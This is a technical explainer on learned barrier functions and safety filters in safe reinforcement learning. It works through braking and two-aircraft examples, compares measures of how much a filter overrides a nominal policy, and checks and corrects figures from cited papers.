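# Learned barrier functions built around a nominal policy in safe reinforcement learning, and their cost to performance

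## What is a barrier function, and how does it override a policy?

A barrier function assigns a number to every state of a system, such as a car or a robot arm, so that the system stays safe as long as the number does not fall below zero. Engineers use it to build a safety filter, which sits between a policy and the machine and changes an action only when that action would let the number drop too fast. The idea comes from control theory and goes back to a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted it because a policy that learns by trial and error is not guaranteed to be safe. However, the machine may perform its task less well when the filter replaces an action the policy chose, and much of the research on learned barrier functions tries to reduce this loss.

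### States, policies and returns

The state x of a system is the set of quantities that determine its future, such as position and velocity. The action u is what the policy can set at each time step, such as an acceleration or a steering rate. The dynamics f give the next state from the current state and action, so that x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) at time step k. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. Control papers also call a policy a controller, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses both words.

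In reinforcement learning, each step also brings a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later ones discounted. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. One way to add safety is to assign a cost to dangerous behaviour and cap the expected total cost. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, point out that this is weaker than a constraint on every step, because a policy can respect the cap on average and still crash on some runs. Barrier functions are meant to enforce the stricter, per-step constraint. They also change the policy as little as possible, so designers can start from a nominal policy, one built or trained for performance that need not be safe.

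### Not yet failed, and still able to avoid failure

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, such as every state in which a car touches an obstacle. Staying outside this set at the next step is not enough, because the system may reach a state from which it can't avoid failure. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has not failed yet, but it can no longer brake in time. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) gives this as the reason a step-by-step constraint can become impossible to satisfy. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) makes the same point about robots that still have room in front of them but move too fast, or point the wrong way, to use it.

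The maximal safe set contains exactly the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, so it excludes these doomed states. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compute it for a simulated vehicle on a race track. At low speed the set nearly fills the track. As speed rises, it shrinks away from the track boundary because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn.

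Finding the maximal safe set exactly takes a lot of computation. The standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the failure set over a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six variables. Designers therefore often settle for a smaller safe set that they can describe and check. This set must be forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it never leaves. A set may be forward invariant under one policy but not another, so forward invariance is a property of a set and a policy together.

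### The barrier condition

A barrier function h replaces reasoning about entire trajectories by a test that looks one step ahead. Its safe set contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0, and all of them lie outside the failure set. In every such state, at least one available action must satisfy

h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − λ) h(x).

The decay rate λ is a number between 0 and 1, the largest fraction of h that a single step may use up. Squires, Konda and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers*, state the condition in an equivalent form and write K(x) for the actions that satisfy it in state x. These are the admissible actions. (Readers who go to the literature should watch the sign. Kushwaha and Biron, for example, put the safe states where h is at most zero, which turns every inequality round.)

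The proof of forward invariance is short. Suppose that h(x_0) ≥ 0 and that the policy picks an admissible action at every step. Then h(x_1) ≥ (1 − λ) h(x_0), and the right-hand side is not negative, because neither factor is. The same step applied k times gives

h(x_k) ≥ (1 − λ)^k h(x_0) ≥ 0,

so the system never leaves the safe set, and never enters the failure set either. In the words of *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023), h can decay only as fast as a geometric sequence, and that sequence has zero as a lower bound.

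The argument holds regardless of where h came from, how good the policy is, or which action in K(x) is chosen, as long as K(x) is never empty inside the safe set. Naive candidates for h, such as distance to the obstacle, fail this requirement. If a vehicle's acceleration changes its velocity now and its position only a step later, no action can change its next position. When that position is past the boundary of the safe set, K(x) is empty, so distance is not a barrier function for this vehicle.

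### The safety filter

Given h, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step. The nominal policy proposes an action û. If û lies in K(x), the filter passes it through unchanged; otherwise, the filter overrides it with the admissible action u that minimises ‖u − û‖². Every action that reaches the machine is therefore admissible, so the invariance proof covers the filtered system whatever the nominal policy does.

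The decay rate λ determines how early the filter intervenes. With λ = 1, the condition becomes h(f(x, u)) ≥ 0, and the filter forbids only actions that cross the boundary. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes tuning λ as a choice between late, aggressive overrides and early, gentle ones. A small λ suits machines with slow actuators or noisy sensors. If λ = 1 and the safe set is the maximal one, the filter blocks only actions after which no policy could avoid failure, as a perfect safety filter would.

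Some filters switch completely to an evasive policy only when the system reaches the boundary, instead of looking for the nearest admissible action. Wang and colleagues call this the least restrictive scheme in principle, but warn that if the nominal policy keeps pushing towards the boundary, control flips back and forth between the two policies and the motion becomes erratic.

The difficulty of the optimisation depends on the dynamics. In discrete time the problem is generally nonconvex, though Schoellig and colleagues note that it is convex when the dynamics are linear and h is concave. Squires and colleagues avoid the nonconvex problem by allowing only a finite list of actions and checking each one.

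The condition is easier to handle in continuous time, where it bounds the rate of change of h along the trajectory, ḣ ≥ −α(h), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, where h = 0, it forbids any decrease in h, which is Nagumo's requirement. Many machines have dynamics of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the action u enters linearly. The barrier condition is then a linear constraint on u, and finding the admissible action nearest to the nominal one becomes a quadratic program, which standard software can solve in real time. If the action has no bounds, Wang and colleagues give a formula for the solution, which adds to the nominal action the smallest correction that makes up any shortfall in ḣ. Real actuators have bounds, and a barrier that ignores them may require an action that the machine cannot deliver.

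### A barrier from a fallback manoeuvre

So far we have assumed that h is given. One general way to construct it starts from a fallback manoeuvre, a fixed evasive policy φ such as "brake steadily" or "turn left". *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (2019) uses this method for aircraft in continuous time, and Squires and colleagues adapt it to discrete time.

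Let ρ(x) be a safety margin, a function that is negative exactly in the failure set; for two aircraft, ρ could be their distance minus the minimum permitted distance. From the state x, simulate the system under φ to get a roll-out x̂_0 = x, x̂_1, x̂_2 and so on. Then define

h(x) = the smallest value of ρ(x̂_k) over all k ≥ 0.

In other words, h(x) is the worst margin that the system would meet if it began the manoeuvre now. (Where no smallest value exists, the greatest lower bound takes its place.)

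This h is a barrier function, because inside the safe set the manoeuvre itself is always admissible. Take a state x with h(x) ≥ 0 and apply φ(x) for one step. The roll-out from the new state is the old roll-out without its first point. A minimum over fewer points cannot be lower, so

h(f(x, φ(x))) ≥ h(x) ≥ (1 − λ) h(x),

where the second inequality holds because h(x) ≥ 0. Hence φ(x) belongs to K(x), and K(x) is not empty. The safe set also avoids the failure set, since the minimum includes the margin at the starting point itself.

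The machine never has to perform the manoeuvre, which serves to define h. The filter accepts any action after which the manoeuvre would still work with enough margin. The proof also limits the size of each override. The filter picks the admissible action nearest to û, and φ(x) is admissible, so the override cannot be larger than the distance between û and φ(x). The maximal safe set contains every state from which some policy could avoid failure, whereas the safe set defined by h contains only states from which φ could, so a clumsy manoeuvre produces a small safe set. Squires and colleagues show that a better manoeuvre, with its larger safe set, does not necessarily make the filter interfere less.

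### The braking example

Squires and colleagues illustrate the construction with a vehicle on a line. Its state is a position p and a velocity v, and the action is an acceleration u. With a time step of 0.1,

p_{k+1} = p_k + 0.1 v_k and v_{k+1} = v_k + 0.1 u_k.

A wall stands at p = 0, so the system is outside the failure set when p ≥ 0 and the margin is ρ = p. The fallback manoeuvre is a constant acceleration of 0.5 away from the wall. The vehicle starts at p = 2, moving toward the wall with v = −1.

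Under the manoeuvre the velocity rises by 0.05 per step and reaches zero after 20 steps. The vehicle covers 1.05 in that time, comes closest to the wall at p = 0.95 and then backs away. So h = 0.95. (The textbook braking distance v²/(2 × 0.5) is 1; the extra 0.05 arises because each position update uses the velocity from the start of the step.)

Now set λ = 0.9 and ask which accelerations are admissible. The next state must have h of at least 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Its position will be 1.9 whatever the action, and its velocity will be w = −1 + 0.1u. If the manoeuvre starts there, the position after j further steps is

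1.9 + 0.1 j w + 0.0025 j(j − 1),

and this must not fall below 0.095 for any j. The tightest case is j = 27, which requires w ≥ −1.3185, and therefore u ≥ −3.185. The admissible actions are all accelerations above about −3.19, up to whatever the engine can deliver. Squires and colleagues print −3.77 for this bound, which their own dynamics rule out: even λ = 1 allows nothing below −3.54.

If the nominal policy proposes −2, the filter leaves the action unchanged, even though it speeds the vehicle up towards the wall. If the policy proposes −4, the filter replaces it with −3.19, an override of size 0.81. That single step reduces h by nine tenths, and in the next state the filter accepts only accelerations of at least +0.17, so the vehicle must start braking at once. The first bound, −3.19, depends strongly on the decay rate. The filter requires u ≥ −1.69 at λ = 0.5 and u ≥ 0.025 at λ = 0.1,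 and at λ = 0 it requires u to be at least the acceleration used in the manoeuvre itself.

The example also shows that the safe set can be smaller than the maximal one. At p = 1 and v = −1, the manoeuvre would carry the vehicle 0.05 past the wall, so h = −0.05 and the state lies outside the safe set. But if the brakes can deliver an acceleration of 2, the vehicle could stop within 0.3 and avoid the wall. The safe set excludes this state only because the manoeuvre brakes so mildly.

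### Four measures of intrusiveness

Intrusiveness is how much the filter overrides the nominal policy, and researchers measure it in different ways. The size of one override is the distance between the nominal action and the action that replaces it. Time under override is the number of steps in which the two actions differ. The summed squared deviation is the sum of the squared override sizes along a trajectory, so a few large corrections can count more than many small ones. Lost return, the only one of these measures based on task performance, is the return of the nominal policy minus that of the filtered one.

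*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) reports the number of corrected steps and the overall size of the corrections, computed as the square root of the summed squared deviation. Wang and colleagues instead measure how much progress the filtered vehicle makes on its task.

The choice can reverse a comparison. If the nominal policy in the braking example does nothing, the vehicle coasts towards the wall at velocity −1. The task is to reach p = 0.5 quickly, with a reward of −1 per step and no discount. Without a filter, the vehicle arrives after 15 steps. The table compares two filters up to arrival, with the same h and differing only in λ.

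| Measure | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single override | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Steps under override | 7 of 16 | 18 of 18 |
| Summed squared deviation | 1.55 | 1.26 |
| Lost return | 1 | 3 |

With λ = 0.9, the filter does not intervene for nine steps, then brakes nearly as hard as the manoeuvre would. With λ = 0.1, it overrides the policy from the first step, initially by only 0.025, and continues at every step after that. The λ = 0.1 filter is less intrusive by override size and summed squares, but more intrusive by time spent overriding and lost return. Both filters choose the nearest admissible action at each step, which does not minimise the loss of performance over the whole journey.

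In less artificial settings too, a filter can intervene often without much loss of performance. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) reports simulations in which a human pilot shares control with an automatic assistant that develops faults. Across the fault scenarios, the safety filter was active between 67 and 100 per cent of the time, but the tracking error, the gap between the intended and the actual path, stayed within 14 per cent of what the pilot achieved alone. In the scenario with the most aggressive assistance, the error grew by 77 per cent without the filter, but with the filter it was 13 per cent lower than the pilot's own. Near-constant override improved performance in that scenario because it replaced bad actions.

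## Does a larger safe set make the override less intrusive?

Enlarging the safe set can make a safety filter less intrusive by moving the set's boundary further from where the policy does its work. *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (2024) defines the "performance-oriented" barrier function as the one whose safe set has the greatest volume, on the grounds that a small set leaves the nominal policy little room for its task. Derajić writes that a larger set can make the filter less conservative, but that how often the filter intervenes also depends on the form of the barrier function h and on the filter's design.

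The caution is justified because enlarging the safe set can rule out actions that the filter used to accept. Even when it only adds actions, the filter may brake more in total. Both can happen with a vehicle moving in a straight line towards a wall. The best argument for larger sets comes from a more realistic problem, in which two aircraft are on a collision course.

### Two aircraft, two fallback manoeuvres

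Squires and colleagues (2021, revised 2022) consider two fixed-wing aircraft that must stay at least a distance D apart. Such aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so a fallback manoeuvre has to keep them apart while both keep moving. The paper takes two manoeuvres from *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications*. The aircraft either both fly straight or both turn in the same direction at the same rate. Each manoeuvre has a formula for the closest approach over all future time, so the filter can compute h without simulation.

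With the "fly straight" manoeuvre, h is the distance by which the aircraft would miss each other if neither turned, minus D. For two aircraft at the same altitude that point straight at each other, that distance is zero, so h = −D. The formula doesn't include their current separation, so the state lies outside the safe set even if they are a hundred kilometres apart and have minutes in which to turn. The simulation in *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* placed the aircraft 400 metres apart with D = 5 metres, and rotated both headings by two degrees so that they would start inside the safe set. The rotation raises the predicted miss distance from zero to about 14 metres.

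Squires and colleagues point out that a distant aircraft could force an override simply by facing the wrong way, and that a hostile pilot could exploit this to push another aircraft off its route. They also cite an earlier result that no finite sensor range is enough for this barrier function, because a relevant aircraft may always be just outside it.

The "turn" manoeuvre works in the head-on case, because two distant aircraft that both turn left fly separate circles. It does badly when the aircraft would pass each other safely without turning. Suppose they approach on parallel lines, each with the other on its left. A left turn would then take each aircraft towards the other. If the lines are less than four turn radii apart, simulated turns begun at some point in the approach will end in a collision.

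The filter has to prevent the aircraft from reaching that moment, so it diverts them until each passes on the other's right. Squires and colleagues find that the aircraft would have stayed many times the required distance apart without the filter, but barely exceed the minimum with it. At the speeds and turn rates used in *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications*, the turn radius is about 78 metres, so the problem arises for lines up to about 310 metres apart, more than sixty times the required five metres. The guarantee still holds, since the aircraft never come closer than D, but the override lengthens the journey and uses up a margin that would have absorbed errors in the aircraft model. The "fly straight" barrier function does not divert the same two aircraft.

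In both cases, the safe set omits a harmless state. Of the two states, the "turn" set contains only the one with the distant head-on aircraft, and the "fly straight" set contains only the one with the passing aircraft. A set containing both states would fix both cases, so the examples so far support enlarging the safe set.

### A method that never shrinks the safe set

The two manoeuvres are crude because they ignore the state, so each aircraft turns left whether the other is on its left or its right. Squires and colleagues propose using the filtered policy as the fallback, since it responds to the state. A filter based on a barrier function h_old, with safe set C_old, first corrects the nominal policy. The filtered policy then serves as the fallback manoeuvre for a new barrier function h_new, whose value is the smallest safety margin the system would reach under that policy.

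The new safe set C_new contains C_old. Starting from any state in C_old, the filtered system stays in C_old forever, because the filter picks only admissible actions. Every state in C_old lies outside the failure set, so the margin ρ is never negative along this trajectory. The worst margin is therefore at least zero. This means h_new ≥ 0 at the starting state, so that state belongs to C_new.

The safe set can also grow. In the paper's example, the vehicle is at position 0.5 with velocity −1, and the old manoeuvre accelerates away from the wall at 1. The vehicle needs a distance of 0.55 to stop, so h_old = −0.05 and the state is outside the old set. If the nominal policy accelerates at 2 instead, the filter allows it. The vehicle then stops within a distance of 0.3, so h_new = 0.2 and the state is inside the new set.

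The construction can be repeated, with each filtered policy serving as the next fallback. Computing h_new exactly requires solving the filter's optimisation problem at every step of every roll-out, which is too slow to do in flight. Squires and colleagues instead train a neural network on simulated roll-outs.

The theorem constrains the sign of h_new but not its size. In one example, the policy coasts towards the wall from position 2 at velocity −1. With the old manoeuvre, a steady acceleration of 0.5, h_old is 0.95 in that state. The filtered policy lets the vehicle come to within 0.5 of the wall or closer, so h_new is at most 0.5. The safe set has not shrunk, but the value of the barrier function has fallen by at least 0.45. In other states the value rises, and there a larger safe set can make the filter stricter.

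### A larger set that admits fewer actions

Squires and colleagues give a counterexample to their own method. The vehicle starts at position 2 with velocity −1, and the old manoeuvre is to accelerate at 0.5. The nominal policy accelerates at 1 only in this starting state and at 0.5 everywhere else. Inside the old safe set, the filter leaves these actions unchanged, so the nominal policy becomes the new fallback.

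The new roll-out begins with one stronger push, after which the velocity is −0.9 instead of −0.95. The vehicle now comes closest to the wall at 1.045, so the barrier function's value in the starting state rises from 0.95 to 1.045. In the states the vehicle can reach next, the old and new fallbacks are identical, and so are the two barrier functions.

With λ = 0.9, the value at the next state had to be at least 0.095 under the old barrier function and must be at least 0.1045 under the new one. The values at the next states are no higher than before, so some actions that met the old minimum don't meet the new one.

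The table gives the lowest admissible acceleration in the starting state. The nominal policy is also rolled out from states outside the old safe set. The last column, which is not in the paper, replaces the old manoeuvre with a steady acceleration of 1, which is better everywhere.

| Decay rate λ | Old barrier | New barrier | Acceleration of 1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.54 | −3.54 | −9.00 |
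| 0.9 | −3.19 | −3.15 | −8.24 |
| 0.5 | −1.69 | −1.49 | −4.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.45 | −0.41 |
| 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

At λ = 0.9, the new barrier function restricts the policy only slightly more than the old one, ruling out accelerations between −3.19 and −3.15. The difference is substantial at λ = 0.1, where the old filter would let the vehicle nearly coast but the new one makes it brake almost as hard as the old manoeuvre.

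For λ = 0.9, Squires and colleagues print −3.67 for the new bound and an impossible −3.77 for the old one, probably because they stopped each roll-out too early. Simulating only 20 steps from the next state gives −3.775 for the old bound. If the action is also restricted to 200 evenly spaced values between −10 and 10, the lowest admissible values are exactly the two printed figures. After an acceleration of −3.77, the vehicle takes 28 steps to reach its lowest position, so a 20-step roll-out misses the collision. Their conclusion still holds because the new bound is higher with or without the error.

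The example depends on the nominal policy behaving differently in a single state, which a real vehicle would almost never hit exactly. A fallback that improved things more evenly might not cause the problem, and the last column of the table partly supports this. A manoeuvre that is twice as strong everywhere admits far more actions than the old one at λ = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. At λ = 0.02, though, it is also stricter than the old one, with a bound of 0.71 against 0.41. When λ is that small, the vehicle must keep nearly all of its present margin, and a better manoeuvre gives it a larger margin to keep.

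### What the decay rate has to do with it

The first row of the table shows no loss of actions, and the same is true for any two barrier functions when λ = 1 and C_new contains C_old. An action is then admissible exactly when it leads to a state inside the safe set, and any action that leads into C_old also leads into C_new. Every action that was admissible in a given state therefore remains admissible with the larger set, so the counterexample requires λ below 1.

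*Tractable Compositions of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cavorsi, Khajenejad and colleagues, 2020) argues that discrete-time barrier functions should use this version of the condition. It shows that some h satisfies the condition on a set if and only if the available actions can keep the system in that set forever, so the condition is no stricter than safety requires. Any smaller λ only removes actions. The paper attributes the extra term to continuous time, where the condition needs a term to relax it away from the boundary. In discrete time, the test on the next state already covers the interior of the set.

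When λ is below 1, the condition compares the values of h in two states, so it matters where the new barrier function is higher and by how much. Let g(x) = h_new(x) − h_old(x) be the gain in state x, and let x′ be the state to which the action u leads. If the old barrier function admits u, then

h_new(x′) = h_old(x′) + g(x′) ≥ (1 − λ) h_old(x) + g(x′).

The new barrier function is certain to admit u as well if the right-hand side is at least (1 − λ) h_new(x), and this is the case when

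g(x′) ≥ (1 − λ) g(x).

An improvement in the present state is harmless as long as enough of it carries over to the next state. In the counterexample, g is 0.095 in the starting state and zero in every state that can follow, so nothing carries over. With the stronger manoeuvre, g is 0.5 at the start and 0.45 after one step at the old acceleration of 0.5, so most of it carries over. This meets the requirement of 0.25 at λ = 0.5 but not the requirement of 0.49 at λ = 0.02.

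The shape of h can matter even when the safe set doesn't change. Suppose we replace h by its square inside the safe set and by minus its square outside. The safe set is the same, but the condition becomes h(x′)² ≥ (1 − λ) h(x)², so h must keep at least a fraction √(1 − λ) of its value instead of 1 − λ. At λ = 0.9, this fraction is 0.32 instead of 0.1. In the braking example, the lowest admissible acceleration rises from −3.19 to −2.40. Comparing two learned barrier functions only by the volume of their safe sets would miss this difference.

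Setting λ = 1 removes the difficulty, but a designer may still have reasons to choose a smaller value. A smaller λ makes the override earlier and gentler. Cavorsi and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term may also help when the model of the system is slightly wrong. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026), which considers filters that keep an aircraft within the limits of safe flight, adds that at a high decay rate, a small change in the state may produce a large change in the filtered action once the constraint becomes active. A designer who lowers λ for these reasons can no longer assume that a larger safe set will admit more actions.

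### Two brakes

Even with λ = 1, the result guarantees only that the nearest admissible action in a given state is at least as close to the nominal one as it was with the smaller safe set. But a different filter soon takes the system into different states, where the overrides needed may be larger.

The effect can be seen in a continuous-time example where a vehicle coasts towards a wall at 1 m/s under a nominal policy that never brakes. One barrier function uses braking at 0.5 m/s² as its fallback manoeuvre, and the other uses braking at 5 m/s². Each filter intervenes only at the boundary of its safe set, the last point at which its fallback manoeuvre can still stop the vehicle in time.

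At speed v, braking at a rate a takes a distance of v²/(2a) and a time of v/a. The squared override, added up over that time, is a² × v/a = av. For the last metre before the wall, this gives:

| | Braking at 0.5 m/s² | Braking at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the wall when braking begins | 1 m | 0.1 m |
| Time under override | 2 s | 0.2 s |
| Largest override | 0.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Summed squared override | 0.5 | 5 |
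| Time to cover the last metre | 2 s | 1.1 s |

The stronger brake has the larger safe set, which contains all of the milder brake's safe set. In every state, its filter accepts any action that the milder brake's filter accepts. Yet it uses ten times the squared effort, because it lets the vehicle coast to a position where only hard braking can keep it safe.

Whether this makes the larger set worse depends on how intrusiveness is measured. Without a filter, the vehicle would reach the wall in one second. The strong brake delays it by a tenth of a second and the mild one by a full second, so a policy rewarded for speed loses much less reward with the strong brake. The total size of the overrides, without squaring, is the same for both filters because each removes 1 m/s. The squared effort, av, is lower for the mild brake and falls towards zero as a does, but the distance at which braking begins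 grows without limit. A filter designed only to minimise squared effort would therefore start braking as far from the wall as it could.

In *Optimal Control Barrier Functions*, Beaver (2024) works out the extreme case of a large safe set by deriving the barrier function that leaves a vehicle as many actions as possible when its acceleration has a fixed limit. For a car following another, the filter allows any speed from which full braking would still preserve the minimum gap. Assuming the car ahead keeps a constant speed, the closing speed may be at most √(2as), where a is the strongest available braking and s is the distance left before the gap reaches its minimum. The filter does nothing inside this set, but on its boundary the car brakes as hard as it can.

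In simulation, Beaver compares this with a more common barrier function that is linear in distance and speed. He finds that the linear function makes the car brake earlier than necessary, because a straight line that stays below the square-root curve must exclude some safe speeds.

Beaver grants that passengers may prefer the earlier and gentler braking, but he argues that comfort should then be part of the controller's stated objective and should not "arise as coincidence" from a poorly chosen barrier function. This is a good argument for separating comfort from safety, but the standard filter chooses the nearest admissible action and cannot compare gentle braking now with hard braking later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) therefore adds a learned estimate of future overrides, so that the filter can correct an action that is still admissible.

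The guarantee also depends on the car ahead not braking, as Beaver notes. If that car does brake, a filter that intervenes only at the last safe moment has no margin left to compensate.

### The maximum of two barriers

For the actions lost in the counterexample, Squires and colleagues propose a repair: keep both barrier functions and use the higher value in each state,

h_max(x) = max(h_1(x), h_2(x)).

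The safe set of h_max is the union of the two safe sets C_1 and C_2, since the higher value is at least zero exactly when one of the two is. To see that h_max is itself a barrier function, take a state x in the union and suppose that h_1(x) ≥ h_2(x). Then h_1(x) ≥ 0, so some action u is admissible under h_1. For any such action, with x′ again the next state,

h_max(x′) ≥ h_1(x′) ≥ (1 − λ) h_1(x) = (1 − λ) h_max(x).

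So h_max admits u as well. If h_2 is higher, the same argument works with h_1 and h_2 swapped. Therefore h_max always has an admissible action inside the union, and it admits every action that the higher barrier function in that state admits.

This is an improvement for the two aircraft. When they are far apart and head-on, the "turn" barrier function has the higher value and places them in the safe set. When they are about to pass each other, the "fly straight" function has the higher value. Flying straight doesn't change that value, so the aircraft aren't forced to take the detour.

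The proof does not guarantee that h_max keeps the actions allowed by the lower barrier function. The 2021 version of the paper claims that h_max keeps all the actions allowed by h_1 throughout C_1 and all those allowed by h_2 throughout C_2. The 2022 version claims only that, in each state of the union, h_max keeps the actions allowed by one or the other. The weaker claim is correct. When h_1(x) < h_2(x), the 2021 proof replaces −(1 − λ) h_2(x) with −(1 − λ) h_1(x) and treats the result as smaller or equal, but it is larger unless λ = 1.

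An example added in 2022 contradicts the earlier claim. It uses two barrier functions with different fallbacks. The first fallback accelerates steadily at 1, and the second coasts until the position is 0.5 or less and then accelerates at 5. With λ = 0.9, Squires and colleagues report lower bounds on the acceleration of −2.56 for the first barrier function, −6.78 for the second and −6.48 for the maximum of the two. They present this as a success because the maximum allows a much wider range of accelerations than the first barrier function, which has the higher value here. But the maximum allows a slightly narrower range than the second, even though the starting state lies in both safe sets.

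These figures are for position 1 and velocity −1. The paper gives the position as 2, but the first barrier function would then be 1.45, not the printed 0.45. The second value is printed as 0.25 but should be 0.35; the error probably arose because rounding in the computer delayed the brake by one step. With exact arithmetic, the lower bounds on acceleration are −2.58 for the first barrier function, −6.64 for the second and −6.50 for the maximum, so an acceleration of −6.6 is admissible under the second but not under the maximum.

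Taking the maximum of the two barrier functions doesn't help with the counterexample that prompted it. In that starting state the new function is higher (1.045 against 0.95), so the maximum sets the same floor as the new function alone. The two functions are equal at the next states. At λ = 0.9 the bound is therefore still −3.15, and accelerations between −3.19 and −3.15 are still excluded. The maximum also can't add any states to the safe set when the two functions come from successive rounds of the method, because the new safe set already contains the old one. It does keep the old actions available in states where the new value is lower, such as those in which the nominal policy coasts towards the wall.

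A remark in the 2022 version still relies on the stronger theorem. According to the remark, the fallback manoeuvre behind h_1 remains admissible under the maximum throughout C_1, so the filter could use it whenever it can't solve its optimisation problem in time. In the counterexample this fails for small λ. At λ = 0.05 the maximum requires an acceleration of at least 0.725, so the manoeuvre's acceleration of 0.5 is inadmissible. The filter would instead have to use the fallback of the barrier function with the higher value in the current state, which here accelerates at 1.

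A different rule would keep all the actions. The filter can test the two barrier conditions separately and accept an action if it satisfies the condition of at least one barrier function whose safe set contains the current state. The next state then lies in that same safe set, so the system never leaves the union. In the counterexample, this brings the bound back to −3.19. However, the filter may rely on the lower barrier function, so the higher value may drop by more than the fraction λ in one step, which makes the approach to the boundary less gradual.

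With a short list of possible actions, the extra test adds almost no computation. Continuous actions make the problem harder because the filter has to choose between two constraints. For λ = 1, Cavorsi and colleagues handle such a choice with binary variables, which let a car pass an obstacle on either the left or the right.

The maximum causes a further difficulty in continuous time, because h_max has a kink wherever the two barrier functions are equal, and its rate of change may not exist there. Smooth approximations of the maximum avoid the kink but exclude part of the safe set. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate constraint for each barrier function and adds a variable that can relax the constraints of those currently below the maximum. Where two barrier functions tie for the maximum, a single action must satisfy both constraints, and the guarantee depends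 on such an action existing. When it does, the filtered action changes continuously and the system can move from one safe set to another. *SafeSpace* applies this method to spacecraft with actuators so weak that each safe set on its own is small. In simulations, the combined set gives the spacecraft considerably more room to operate than the standard method does.

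## Can the policy's own behaviour define the safe set?

A policy can serve as its own fallback manoeuvre, so that h is the smallest safety margin the policy would reach if it kept running. Designers then need only a way to run the policy and observe the result, not a formula for an evasive manoeuvre. But a fallback's action is always admissible inside its own safe set, so a filter built from the nominal policy never overrides that policy there. This first safe set therefore contains only states in which the policy needs no filter.

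The filter becomes useful outside this set, where the policy alone would fail. Suppose the nominal policy in the braking example is a steady acceleration of 0.5. It cannot stop the vehicle in time from position 1 at velocity −1, where h = −0.05. With λ = 1, the barrier condition requires the next state to lie in the safe set, and an acceleration of about 0.77 for a single step achieves this. The policy can then stop the vehicle by itself, so a barrier function fitted to the filtered policy has a larger safe set.

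Such a rescue is not guaranteed, because there may be no admissible action outside the safe set. Even if one exists, when λ is below 1 the condition requires the vehicle to make up only a fraction λ of its shortfall at each step, which may be too slow.

### Fitting a barrier to roll-outs

Squires and colleagues draw a starting state at random, run the nominal policy for T steps and record the lowest margin. After many such runs, they train a neural network to predict the lowest margin from the starting state. They deliberately start some runs in unsafe states, because a network trained only on safe ones would be biased towards predicting that every state is safe. T must be long enough to include any collision, and for small aircraft they suggest using the battery life.

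They then filter the nominal policy with the fitted h, run the filtered policy from new starting states and fit h again. Since a new barrier function can exclude actions that the old one allowed, they keep the maximum of the two. Storing one network per round would use more memory each round, so they take the maximum in the training data instead. They label each starting state with the higher of the current prediction and the newly recorded margin, then train a single network on these labels.

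The guarantees of the maximum would hold in each round if the predictions were exact, but the maximum also preserves a learned function's errors. If the network wrongly rates a state as safe and the next roll-out from it ends in a collision, the label keeps the old, higher value.

To guard against overestimates, Squires and colleagues lower the prediction by three standard deviations. They estimate the deviation by running the network 50 times with a random half of its units switched off. Even so, the lowered prediction was too high in 1 to 2.5 per cent of validation cases. If the errors were normally distributed with that deviation, it would be too high in only about 0.13 per cent, so the estimate understates the real uncertainty. Squires and colleagues accept that they lose the strict safety guarantee.

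The margin also affects which actions are admissible. It is wider in unfamiliar states, so an action that leads into one can lower the adjusted h even if the true worst margin stays the same.

The filter still needs an estimate of how each action would change h, which normally requires a model of the dynamics. Squires and colleagues replace the model with a second learned function that takes the state and action and predicts the change in h. Its training target is the lowest margin from step 1 onwards minus the lowest margin from step 0 onwards.

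If both numbers come from the same roll-out, this difference is never negative, because leaving out a point cannot lower a minimum. A network trained on it would predict that no action reduces h, and the filter would accept every action inside the safe set. A correct target needs two roll-outs from the same state. One takes the action being evaluated and then follows the policy, and the other follows the policy from the start. The change in h is the lowest margin of the first roll-out from step 1 onwards, minus the lowest margin of the second from step 0 onwards.

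### Two aircraft with three turn rates

The simulation again uses the two fixed-wing aircraft. Each flies at 15 metres per second at constant altitude and can fly straight or turn left or right at 12 degrees per second. This gives only nine combinations of actions, so the filter can check them all. The aircraft start at random positions and headings in a square 400 metres wide, and they count as colliding if they come within 25 metres of each other. The first network learned from 50,000 runs of a policy that steers towards waypoints and ignores the other aircraft.

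The revised version of the paper reports these collision rates:

| Round | With the learned barrier | Nominal policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 9.0% |

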